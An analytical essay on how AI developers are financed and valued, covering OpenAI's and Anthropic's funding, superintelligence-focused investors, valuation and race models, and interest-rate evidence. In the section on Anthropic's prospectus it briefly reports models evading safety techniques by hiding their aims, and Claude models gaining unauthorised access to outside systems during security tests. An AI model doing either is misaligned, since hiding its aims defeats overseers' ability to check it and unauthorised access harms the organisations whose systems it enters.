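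*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. On OpenAI's forecasts, that would be about $7 billion for 2026 and $21 billion for 2027, unless the payments first reach a limit, whose size the companies haven't disclosed. If a panel had confirmed AGI at the end of 2027, the October 2025 terms would have let OpenAI keep all its revenue from 2028 to 2030. Under the present terms, Microsoft would keep collecting its share until the payments reached the limit.

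This doesn't prove that either company has stopped expecting AGI. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and accepted a limit on the payments it receives from OpenAI, and in return it no longer has to worry about a panel's verdict. That protection is worth most to a company that thinks AGI may come soon. OpenAI gave up a possible escape from the payments, but it can now sell through Amazon and others. It may also find it easier to list its shares without a contract that depends on a term as disputed as AGI.

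### Anthropic's first rounds

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Hobart (2026) notes in *Understanding Anthropic* that four of them had helped write a 2020 paper on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more data and compute. The founders were betting that this improvement would continue. Hobart, who writes a newsletter for investors, recalls that the idea of a laboratory more cautious and less commercial than OpenAI seemed like a joke at first.

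Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also took part. In April 2022, Anthropic announced another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about $500 million, roughly 70% of the money in the two rounds.

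Tallinn's behaviour fits his stated concern about safety. In March 2023, he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. A pause would have held back Anthropic as well as its competitors, so an investor interested only in profit would have been unlikely to ask for one.

Bankman-Fried is harder to classify. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, and had promised to give away most of his fortune. He was also a trader who took enormous risks, and a US court later convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers. Anthropic gave him non-voting shares for his $500 million and kept him off its board. Dario Amodei has said that Bankman-Fried seemed to care about AI safety but showed enough warning signs that Anthropic limited his role in this way.

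FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy administrators had to sell whatever they could to repay customers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts FTX's stake at roughly 8% of Anthropic and reports a 2024 sale to institutional investors for $884 million. That sale covered about two-thirds of the shares, and the rest sold for about $450 million. Even if later share issues had halved the stake, it would have been worth about $60 billion at Anthropic's listing.

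These were secondary sales, so the money went to the seller and not to Anthropic. Shares that an effective altruist had bought went to general investors, including an Abu Dhabi fund and the trading firm Jane Street. An early investor's reasons for buying are weak evidence of what the next owner of the same shares wants.

### Believers with large sums

Masayoshi Son has made the largest identifiable bet on superintelligence with other people's money. In June 2024, he told SoftBank's shareholders that he was born to bring it about, and predicted that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than humans within about ten years. SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion in October 2025, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. In February 2026, it committed another $30 billion, which brought its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%. The next month, it arranged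 a $40 billion loan to help pay for the investment.

Selling other assets and borrowing are much better evidence than speeches, since SoftBank will lose heavily if OpenAI fails. But OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users when SoftBank made most of this investment, so someone who expected only a very large software company might also have bought shares. SoftBank has other business at stake too, since it develops data centres for OpenAI and owns most of the chip designer Arm.

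Son's record is another reason to treat his statements with caution. He was already predicting superintelligence in 2017, when he raised an investment fund of nearly $100 billion. Some of the fund's largest investments went to the taxi company Uber and the office rental company WeWork, which had little to do with superintelligence.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence could follow within a few years. He then started a hedge fund of the same name based on this forecast. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and by August 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Investors agreed to leave their money in the fund for several years, which suggests that many of them took the forecast seriously.

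A US regulatory filing listed about $5.5 billion in stock and option positions for the fund at the end of 2025. The fund has mostly traded the listed shares of chip makers, power suppliers and data centre companies. It usually buys these shares from other investors, so little of its money goes directly to a frontier developer. Its buying can still help developers indirectly if it pushes up a data centre company's share price, because the company can then raise money more cheaply.

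Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's laboratory, raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion. Its investors included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Greenoaks, as well as Alphabet and Nvidia. The company had no revenue and no plans for an early product, so investors who bought at $32 billion were paying for research that might earn nothing for many years.

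The investors had one other way to make money, which was a sale to a larger competitor. A laboratory with famous researchers can be worth a great deal to such a company even if it never finishes a product. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder Daniel Gross. Alphabet and Nvidia also stood to gain as suppliers, since Sutskever's researchers need chips.

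More such laboratories followed. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known research, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026. A month earlier, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs. LeCun has long argued that language models like those of OpenAI and Anthropic won't reach human-level intelligence, and is working on a different kind of model. His investors may expect superintelligence, or they may only think that better models of the physical world will be useful for robots. Investors' willingness to fund a laboratory without a product shows that they are patient, but not necessarily that they expect superintelligence.

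Mark Zuckerberg doesn't need to persuade outside investors. In July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", and he has hired researchers with pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg has said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too late to superintelligence would be worse.

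Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes but owns only about 13% of the company, so other shareholders bear about 87% of any loss. His share of the $34.9 billion that Meta spent on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026 was about $4.5 billion, which is more than investors put into Safe Superintelligence in its first year. Part of the equipment also serves Meta's existing apps and would be worth buying without any hope of superintelligence.

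### What Anthropic told its buyers

Anthropic's prospectus describes unusually directly what ordinary investors were paying for. It also shows how little they can do if they disagree with the plan.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. In a November amendment, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. That definition comes from the company's safety framework, and meeting it would trigger extra safety rules.

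This is the closest Anthropic came to telling buyers that superintelligence might be near. If AI speeds up AI research, each model can help produce a better one sooner, and progress might become very fast. But researchers may still have to wait for chips or for the results of long experiments, and the remaining problems may get harder.

Anthropic also described the same development as a danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misbehaving models could undermine its research or plant weaknesses in future models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their aims, so it may become less able to measure whether they are safe.

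Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. It also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

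Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic is in the filing. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings, but Mowshowitz thinks the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine technical matter, and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company describes harms to the public mainly as possible costs to itself.

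All three can be right. About 30% of the filing deals with risk, but US law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, and a company that leaves out an important danger may owe them damages, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. The warnings show that Anthropic considers a catastrophe possible, but they give no probability, and buyers could easily treat them as legal routine.

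Those buyers weren't put off, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Extinction is an odd risk for an investor to weigh, because someone who refuses to buy the shares would die as well. A purely selfish investor might therefore ignore it and consider only the futures in which people survive.

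**Dividends.** Mowshowitz writes of Anthropic that "There Will Be No Dividends". For the foreseeable future, shareholders can make money only by selling their shares for more than they paid. If Anthropic built superintelligence and earned trillions of dollars, they would still have to wait for its board to declare a dividend, or sell to people who expected one.

Anthropic's directors have more freedom than usual to put other goals ahead of profit because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Unlike OpenAI's 2019 terms, the prospectus sets no cap on what shareholders can earn. Axios wrote in June that the directors' freedom could lead some investors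 to pay less for the stock.

**Control.** Anthropic told buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which shareholders vote. The co-founders' special share keeps a majority of the general shareholder vote no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the special share. That share ends only if the group that holds it includes fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

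The finances of Anthropic's founders suggest that they care about more than profit. Each owned about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, 846.8 million shares worth $70 billion, into a fund for public benefit.

Investors regularly accept weak voting rights in companies that sell ordinary software, so buying shares on such terms doesn't show that someone believes in superintelligence. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes have done better than comparable stocks in their first three years, so buyers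 may have little reason to object.

### How much of the money comes from believers?

The amounts don't support the claim that believers in superintelligence supply most of the money. The table divides OpenAI and Anthropic's three largest share sales of 2026 by type of buyer. The supplier figure for Anthropic's May round is the $15 billion that, according to Augment, large cloud companies had already committed. The figures for the November listing come from Anthropic and exclude shares sold by existing holders.

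| $ billion | Suppliers | SoftBank | Funds, the public and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, round ending in March | 80 | 30 | 12 | 122 |
| Anthropic, May round | 15 | 0 | 50 | 65 |
| Anthropic, November listing | 26 | 0 | 92 | 118 |
| **Total** | **121** | **30** | **154** | **305** |
| **Share of total** | **40%** | **10%** | **50%** | |

The suppliers' share is probably a little too low, because Microsoft is among the other investors in OpenAI's round, and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix took part in Anthropic's May round. But $35 billion of Amazon's commitment is conditional, and without it suppliers account for 32%, SoftBank for 11% and everyone else for 57%.

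Some of the funds and individuals in the last group surely expect superintelligence too. Depending on how many do, believers supplied between about 10% and 60% of the money, probably much nearer 10%. Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, for example, invest savers' money in hundreds of companies. They had plenty of reason to invest in Anthropic without expecting superintelligence, because its revenue was growing more than tenfold a year when they bought.

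The suppliers' reasons for investing are easier to see in their contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after its listing and Google 13.7%. Those non-voting stakes give them little formal influence over safety. But Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion with them, which would justify a large investment even if Claude never became much smarter.

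OpenAI depends more on investors who expect superintelligence than the totals suggest, because SoftBank supplied most of the March funding that didn't come from Amazon or Nvidia. If Son had lost interest, OpenAI would have needed to raise that money from other financial investors, and its slow autumn round suggests it might have struggled to do so.

Investors who expect superintelligence have also had more influence than their share of the money would suggest, because they invested first. Anthropic's first two rounds raised $704 million, about 0.5% of the $141 billion it had raised before its listing. Google's first investment, reportedly about $300 million, became public in February 2023, and Amazon's followed that September. Until then, Anthropic paid for its chips and researchers mostly with money from Bankman-Fried's companies, Tallinn and a few others who took superintelligence seriously.

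## How the prospect of superintelligence affects a company's price

An investor who thinks superintelligence is unlikely may still be paying mostly for the chance of it. A 5% chance of being worth $30 trillion in ten years can account for more than half of a company's price today. Shareholders might collect much less than $30 trillion, though, because competitors, later investors and governments could all take a part. If investors expect most of the gain to go to whichever company reaches superintelligence first, developers have a strong reason to hurry.

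### Adding up possible futures

One way to value a company is to list the ways its future might go and weigh each by its probability:

Price today = Σ (pᵢ × Vᵢ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Vᵢ is what the company would be worth in that outcome. The investor multiplies the two for each outcome, and Σ means adding up the results. The letter t is the number of years until the outcome, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand for waiting and taking the risk.

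Suppose a company has three possible futures and its investors demand a return of 12% a year. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from the research firm PitchBook, uses the same rate. At 12%, a dollar expected in ten years is worth about 32 cents today.

| Outcome in ten years | Probability | Value then, $ trillion | Contribution to today's price, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 5% | 30 | 0.48 |
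| Large ordinary business | 45% | 2 | 0.29 |
| Failure | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.77** |

The prospect of superintelligence accounts for 62.5% of the company's price, even though superintelligence almost certainly won't happen. At 25 times yearly profit, a company worth $30 trillion would need to earn $1.2 trillion a year, or about 1% of what the world now produces, so the $30 trillion figure is less absurd than it looks.

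If the chance of the $2 trillion outcome stayed at 45%, the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's autumn round would require about a 10% chance of superintelligence. Each extra percentage point adds about $97 billion to the valuation, roughly twice the cash that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. Nobody can estimate this chance to within a percentage point, so two careful investors could easily disagree about the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

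Timing matters nearly as much. If the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, arrived in five years instead of ten, the company would be worth $1.36 trillion today.

Investors can justify a high price without assuming superintelligence. In June, Rolfes valued Anthropic at $180 billion to $290 billion in a bad case, $550 billion to $875 billion in a middle case and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion in a good one. The good case assumes revenue of $400 billion to $500 billion in 2030, which would be extraordinary growth, but for a company that still sells software. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion listing price falls within the good case's valuation range.

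The headline valuation of a private funding round can also exaggerate what investors think a company is worth. Investors often buy preferred shares, which may entitle them to their money back before other shareholders get anything. News reports apply the price of these safer shares to every share in the company. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found headline valuations were, on average, about 48% above the fair value of common shares.

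### Paying in stages

Investors rarely pay for the whole attempt at once. Suppose a laboratory needs $4 billion to train its next model and, a year later, $16 billion to train a much larger one. The first model has a 20% chance of showing that the method works. If it does, the larger model will make the laboratory worth $80 billion. Otherwise the laboratory will be worth nothing.

An investor who commits all $20 billion at the start has a 20% chance of getting $80 billion. That chance is worth $16 billion on average, so the investor expects to lose $4 billion. An investor who pays in stages risks only $4 billion at first. One time in five, this investor pays the other $16 billion and gets $80 billion, for an average gain of $8.8 billion after subtracting the first payment. The laboratory's chances are the same in both cases, so the $12.8 billion difference comes entirely from being able to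 stop after the first payment.

Economists call this right to continue, wait or stop a real option. Kurz and colleagues point out that a standard valuation based on a single path of projected profits leaves out the option's value. The arrangement is risky for the developer, because one disappointing model can leave it without money for the next.

Early results can move the price sharply because they change the probability of the most valuable outcome. Suppose the invented company's next model will pass some difficult test with a probability of 80% if the company is on course for superintelligence, and 20% if it isn't. Investors should then revise their estimates as follows:

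| | Before the test | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence | 5% | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| Chance of large ordinary business | 45% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| Chance of failure | 50% | 43.5% | 51.9% |
| **Price, $ trillion** | **0.77** | **1.93** | **0.43** |

Even after a pass, superintelligence remains unlikely, but the price is two and a half times as high.

Real prices also jump between funding rounds, often for more ordinary reasons such as revenue growth. Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold, from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion the following May, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). Its annual revenue run rate rose about ninefold over roughly the same period, from just over $5 billion to more than $47 billion, so investors could pay the higher price without becoming more confident about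 superintelligence.

A company's share price can swing widely within hours. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which reduced the company's value by about $260 billion. In the invented example, a drop of less than three percentage points in the chance of superintelligence would reduce the value by the same amount.

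### Who would collect the gains?

A company can earn very little from a technology that is worth a great deal to the world. If several developers had similar AI systems, customers could choose the cheapest, and prices would fall towards the cost of running them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. At that rate, AI would have to create around $55 trillion of value a year, nearly half of what the world now produces, for developers to earn $1.2 trillion between them. Superintelligence might be worth that much, but the invented company would have to earn all of the $1.2 trillion itself.

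Other companies may also own something that a developer needs to turn its technology into a product, such as factories, laboratories or a sales network. In one project that Peterson describes, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in its automated laboratory. The project cut the cost of producing one protein system by 40%. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and neither company has said publicly whether OpenAI gets a share.

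Peterson also calculates how much of the market OpenAI and Anthropic would need if they earned money only by selling access to AI. To justify their spring valuations at a 15% discount rate, they would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion a year after ten years. If customers worldwide spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services by then, the two companies would have to collect 56% of it. With a 10% discount rate and much higher profit margins, they would need only 15%. About three-quarters of the value in the first case comes from cash they would earn after the tenth year, so they would have to keep their market position for a long time.

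Prices already show signs of pressure. Peterson cites data from the cloud company Vercel, where customers' use of OpenAI models nearly doubled in volume between June and July 2026, but the value of that use at published prices rose by only about 15%.

Later funding rounds also reduce current shareholders' part of any gain. If a company sells new shares amounting to 5% of its ownership each year, today's shares will represent about 60% of the company after ten years.

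Governments might take a share through taxes or take control of the company. They would have the strongest reasons to do so if it had built superintelligence, so this risk mostly affects the outcome that accounts for most of the company's price. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

The US government must pay "just compensation" when it seizes private property, but that might be less than shareholders expect. Two special shares control Anthropic, and neither has a claim on its profits. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) suggests that the government could seize only those two shares and pay far less than the whole company is worth. Ordinary shareholders would keep their claim on profits, but the government would decide whether the company tried to make any. Porcaro thinks this is unlikely to happen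 soon, and a court might well reject it.

This table applies some of these losses to the invented company. The sizes of the losses are assumptions.

| What happens | Price today, $ trillion |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.77 |
| A tax takes half of the $30 trillion | 0.53 |
| Later rounds leave today's shares with 60% of the company | 0.46 |
| Competition reduces the $30 trillion to $10 trillion | 0.45 |
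| All three | 0.22 |

OpenAI's old profit cap would have limited the gains in a similar way.

Superintelligence might also make money matter less, because if most goods became very cheap, shareholders might have little use for another million dollars. But if AI took over most jobs, the shares would pay out just as people lost their wages, which could make the shares more valuable to anyone who now lives on a salary. Investors therefore can't be sure whether these effects together should raise or lower the price.

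### Outcomes in which everyone loses

In the formula, a catastrophe that kills everyone has a value of zero, the same as an ordinary bankruptcy. If 10 percentage points of the invented company's 50% chance of failure were a chance of human extinction, its price would still be $0.77 trillion.

Suppose the company finds a faster but more dangerous way to develop its models. The chance of superintelligence rises from 5% to 6%, the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 12%, and the chance of ordinary failure falls from 40% to 37%. The company's price should rise by about $97 billion. Shareholders gain from the higher chance of success, and they lose nothing financially from the shift towards extinction because their shares would be worthless after either extinction or bankruptcy.

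The risk of a catastrophe lowers a company's price if the catastrophe might destroy the company when it would otherwise have succeeded. If that risk is 10% however well the company would otherwise have done, it reduces the price by 10%. This reduction covers only the lost value of the shares, and leaves out the lives of the shareholders and everyone else.

### Why developers might race

If the invented company delays its next model by six months to test it more thoroughly, the delay alone lowers its price by about $43 billion, because every payoff comes later. If investors also conclude that a rival will reach superintelligence first, and lower their estimate of the chance of the $30 trillion outcome from 5% to 3%, the price falls by roughly another $183 billion, to $0.55 trillion. To raise $50 billion, the owners would then have to give up 9.1% of the company instead of 6.5%.

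Founders who control the votes can accept a lower share price, but a company that needs new money every year can't ignore its price for long. Anthropic has enough cash to wait, yet Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Mills reports that Anthropic admits capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Each of n teams chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. After a safe win, the losers get nothing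 if e is 1 and half as much as the winner if e is 0.5.

The model assumes that each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and that no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1 ÷ n of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

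s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ set at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Losers get nothing (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Losers get half as much as the winner (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

These numbers aren't forecasts, but they show why it matters how investors expect the winner and the losers to divide the gains.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of AI development instead of safety. Three laboratories each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning. A laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are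 level. The laboratories care only about their own final value, not about sales along the way or harm to other people.

The table shows how long they take to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Three laboratories in Gan's model | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival matters twice as much | 14.6 | 81% |
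| Main case | 18 | 75% |
| Early arrival matters half as much | 29 | 49% |
| Early arrival doesn't affect the prize | 55 | 12% |
| All follow one rule that maximises their joint value | 69 | 6% |

A laboratory that slows down loses some of its chance at the prize, and it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes about 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

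Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the importance of early arrival so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The model is evidence that competition could make a race much faster, but it is not evidence that the chance of a catastrophe is 75%.

Other models differ on whether greater danger would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes two players and a winner-take-all prize. A catastrophe harms both players equally whoever causes it, so even an enormous danger doesn't affect their choice between racing and waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can keep adjusting their speed. They race when the danger is low, but a higher danger can lead both to hold back. Which result is closer to reality probably depends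 on whether companies can see what their rivals are doing and respond in time.

Heavy spending doesn't prove that a company expects superintelligence soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the company may only fear what would happen if a competitor developed superintelligence first.

### How much is a lead worth?

The case for racing is much weaker if leads are short and customers can easily switch, because arriving a few months early then isn't worth much extra danger. Rolfes estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has a half-life of six to twelve months. In June, Axios wrote that Anthropic's lead in the AI race "could be fleeting". Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that users liked less than OpenAI's.

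Customers may also give AI developers a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that bear some of the costs when an AI system goes wrong and will therefore pay more for a safer one. Competition between those businesses generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This incentive is strongest for harms that a customer would notice and pay for, and much weaker for a catastrophe that affects everyone.

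Rolfes argues that switching costs last longer than technical leads. A company that has built Claude into its software and legal checks may keep using it after a slightly better model appears. Early success could therefore be valuable even if models became nearly interchangeable.

The strongest reason to think that future leads will matter more is that AI may speed up AI research. At full speed in Gan's model, progress takes 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to finish. A laboratory three months behind would be halfway when the leader finished. It would still catch up three months later, unless the leader had used that time to gain a lasting advantage.

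An expectation of superintelligence can raise share prices without creating a race. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the industry builds superintelligence, and five equally placed developers compete for $30 trillion. If the winner takes everything, each has a 5% chance of $30 trillion. If they share the gains equally, each has a 25% chance of $6 trillion. Each developer's expected gain is $1.5 trillion in both cases, so investors should pay about the same for its shares. But a developer gains far more from being first if the winner takes everything.

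## What market prices show about investors' beliefs

At the end of March 2026, 30-year US government bonds paid about 2.75% a year above inflation. If investors had felt sure that AI would soon transform the economy, they would probably have demanded far more than 10%. In the autumn, OpenAI struggled to sell $20 billion of shares, while Anthropic, with more revenue and much smaller losses, sold nearly six times as much. Both the bond yields and the share sales suggest that most investors aren't counting on superintelligence. But a small chance of superintelligence would hardly affect bond yields, even if that chance accounted for much of an AI developer's valuation.

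### What each explanation predicts

Investors may fund AI developers because revenue is growing fast or because they expect superintelligence. Either reason could justify a high valuation, so a high valuation can't show which one matters more. The two explanations make different predictions about other things:

| | Investors care mainly about revenue | Investors care mainly about superintelligence |
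|---|---|---|
| Long-term interest rates | Little effect | Much higher, if most investors expect it soon |
| Two developers with similar technology | The one with better sales and smaller losses is worth more | Similar valuations |
| News that moves share prices | Sales and costs | What new models can do |
| Laboratories without revenue | Little funding | Plenty of funding |

The explanations overlap, because fast revenue growth is also evidence that AI is becoming more useful. An investor who expects superintelligence may prefer a company with more customers, since it can pay for more research.

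### The interest-rate test

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using interest rates to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. Share prices are hard to use for this because faster growth might raise companies' profits but would also raise the return that investors demand, and a risk of extinction would make shares less valuable.

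Both possibilities should push interest rates up. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer them more. In its simplest form, the theory is:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of death, and g is the yearly growth in what people consume. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

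With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, γ of 1 and growth of 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but people expected a 10% risk of extinction each year, the rate would be 12%. Economists disagree about γ, but even if it were 0.5, growth of 30% would imply a rate of 16%.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields are real interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also used forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries and found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth.

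This is reasonable evidence for ordinary changes in growth, but none of these countries has grown by 30% a year, so applying it to superintelligence means extrapolating far beyond the data. Other researchers have found a weak or even negative link between growth and interest rates, though mostly using shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation.

In a January 2023 online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

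### What current rates can rule out

Real rates have risen since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. Real rates were probably similar in the autumn. The US government paid about 5% on ordinary ten-year bonds in late October, so the real rate was 2% to 3% if buyers expected inflation of 2% to 3%.

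Halperin contrasts these rates with the beliefs of people in San Francisco who are investing tens of billions of dollars because they expect something like another Industrial Revolution. He thinks bond prices rule out a confident expectation of 30% growth in the near future, but says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%.

The test is much weaker against a modest chance of explosive growth. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its owner in a future where everyone is extremely rich or dead, so its price depends almost entirely on the ordinary futures. This table uses the same formula and assumes that growth either stays at 1% or jumps to 30% after ten years:

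| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 20.5% |

A 5% chance of superintelligence raises the rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice among the other things that affect interest rates. In the earlier example of an invented AI company, the same 5% chance accounted for more than half of the share price. Investors could therefore be paying mostly for the chance of superintelligence when they buy AI shares, even though bond yields look normal.

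If the real rate would be 2% without any prospect of transformative AI, the current rate of 2.75% is consistent with bond buyers seeing about a 20% chance of it. If the rate would otherwise be 1%, the chance is about 40%, and if it would be 2.75% anyway, the chance is zero. Nobody knows which baseline is right. Halperin attributes much of the rise in rates since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation, and technology companies' borrowing for data centres has probably added to it. The current rate is therefore good evidence that bond buyers don't feel sure of explosive growth within 30 years, but poor evidence of whether they see a 2% or a 20% chance of it.

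### Who buys bonds, and who can bet against them

Many owners of government bonds buy them for reasons unrelated to AI. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to match payments they have promised, and central banks buy them to manage the economy or hold reserves. Their purchases can keep interest rates low even if many other people expect superintelligence.

In principle, better-informed investors could correct the price. Someone who thinks rates are far too low can borrow 30-year bonds, sell them, and buy them back after the price falls. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2.75% to 5%, its price would fall by about 48%, and this investor would make a large profit without waiting for superintelligence.

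But if the rate first fell by half a percentage point, the investor would be down about 16% and might have to close the bet before it paid off. The most this bet can earn is the price of the bonds, while shares in a successful developer can rise to many times their purchase price. A believer in superintelligence would probably choose the shares, leaving the bond market mostly to other investors.

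Ordinary people can do even less to push up interest rates, because a worker who expects to be rich in 2040 can't easily borrow against that expectation. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down.

Uncertainty also pushes rates down, because people save more when they might end up poor. With γ at 1, the formula subtracts half the variance of growth. If expected growth rose from 1% to 3% but the standard deviation of growth was 20%, the real rate would still be about 2%. Investors could therefore expect AI to triple economic growth but be so unsure about it that interest rates don't change.

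*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises a different objection, that there is more than one kind of economic growth. Producing more of today's goods makes each extra dollar less valuable, but inventing new goods may not. Someone who expects AI to produce an expensive treatment for ageing by 2045 has a good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. The link would also break if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. Neither exception applies to extinction, so low rates are somewhat better evidence that bond buyers don't expect to die soon than that they don't expect to get rich.

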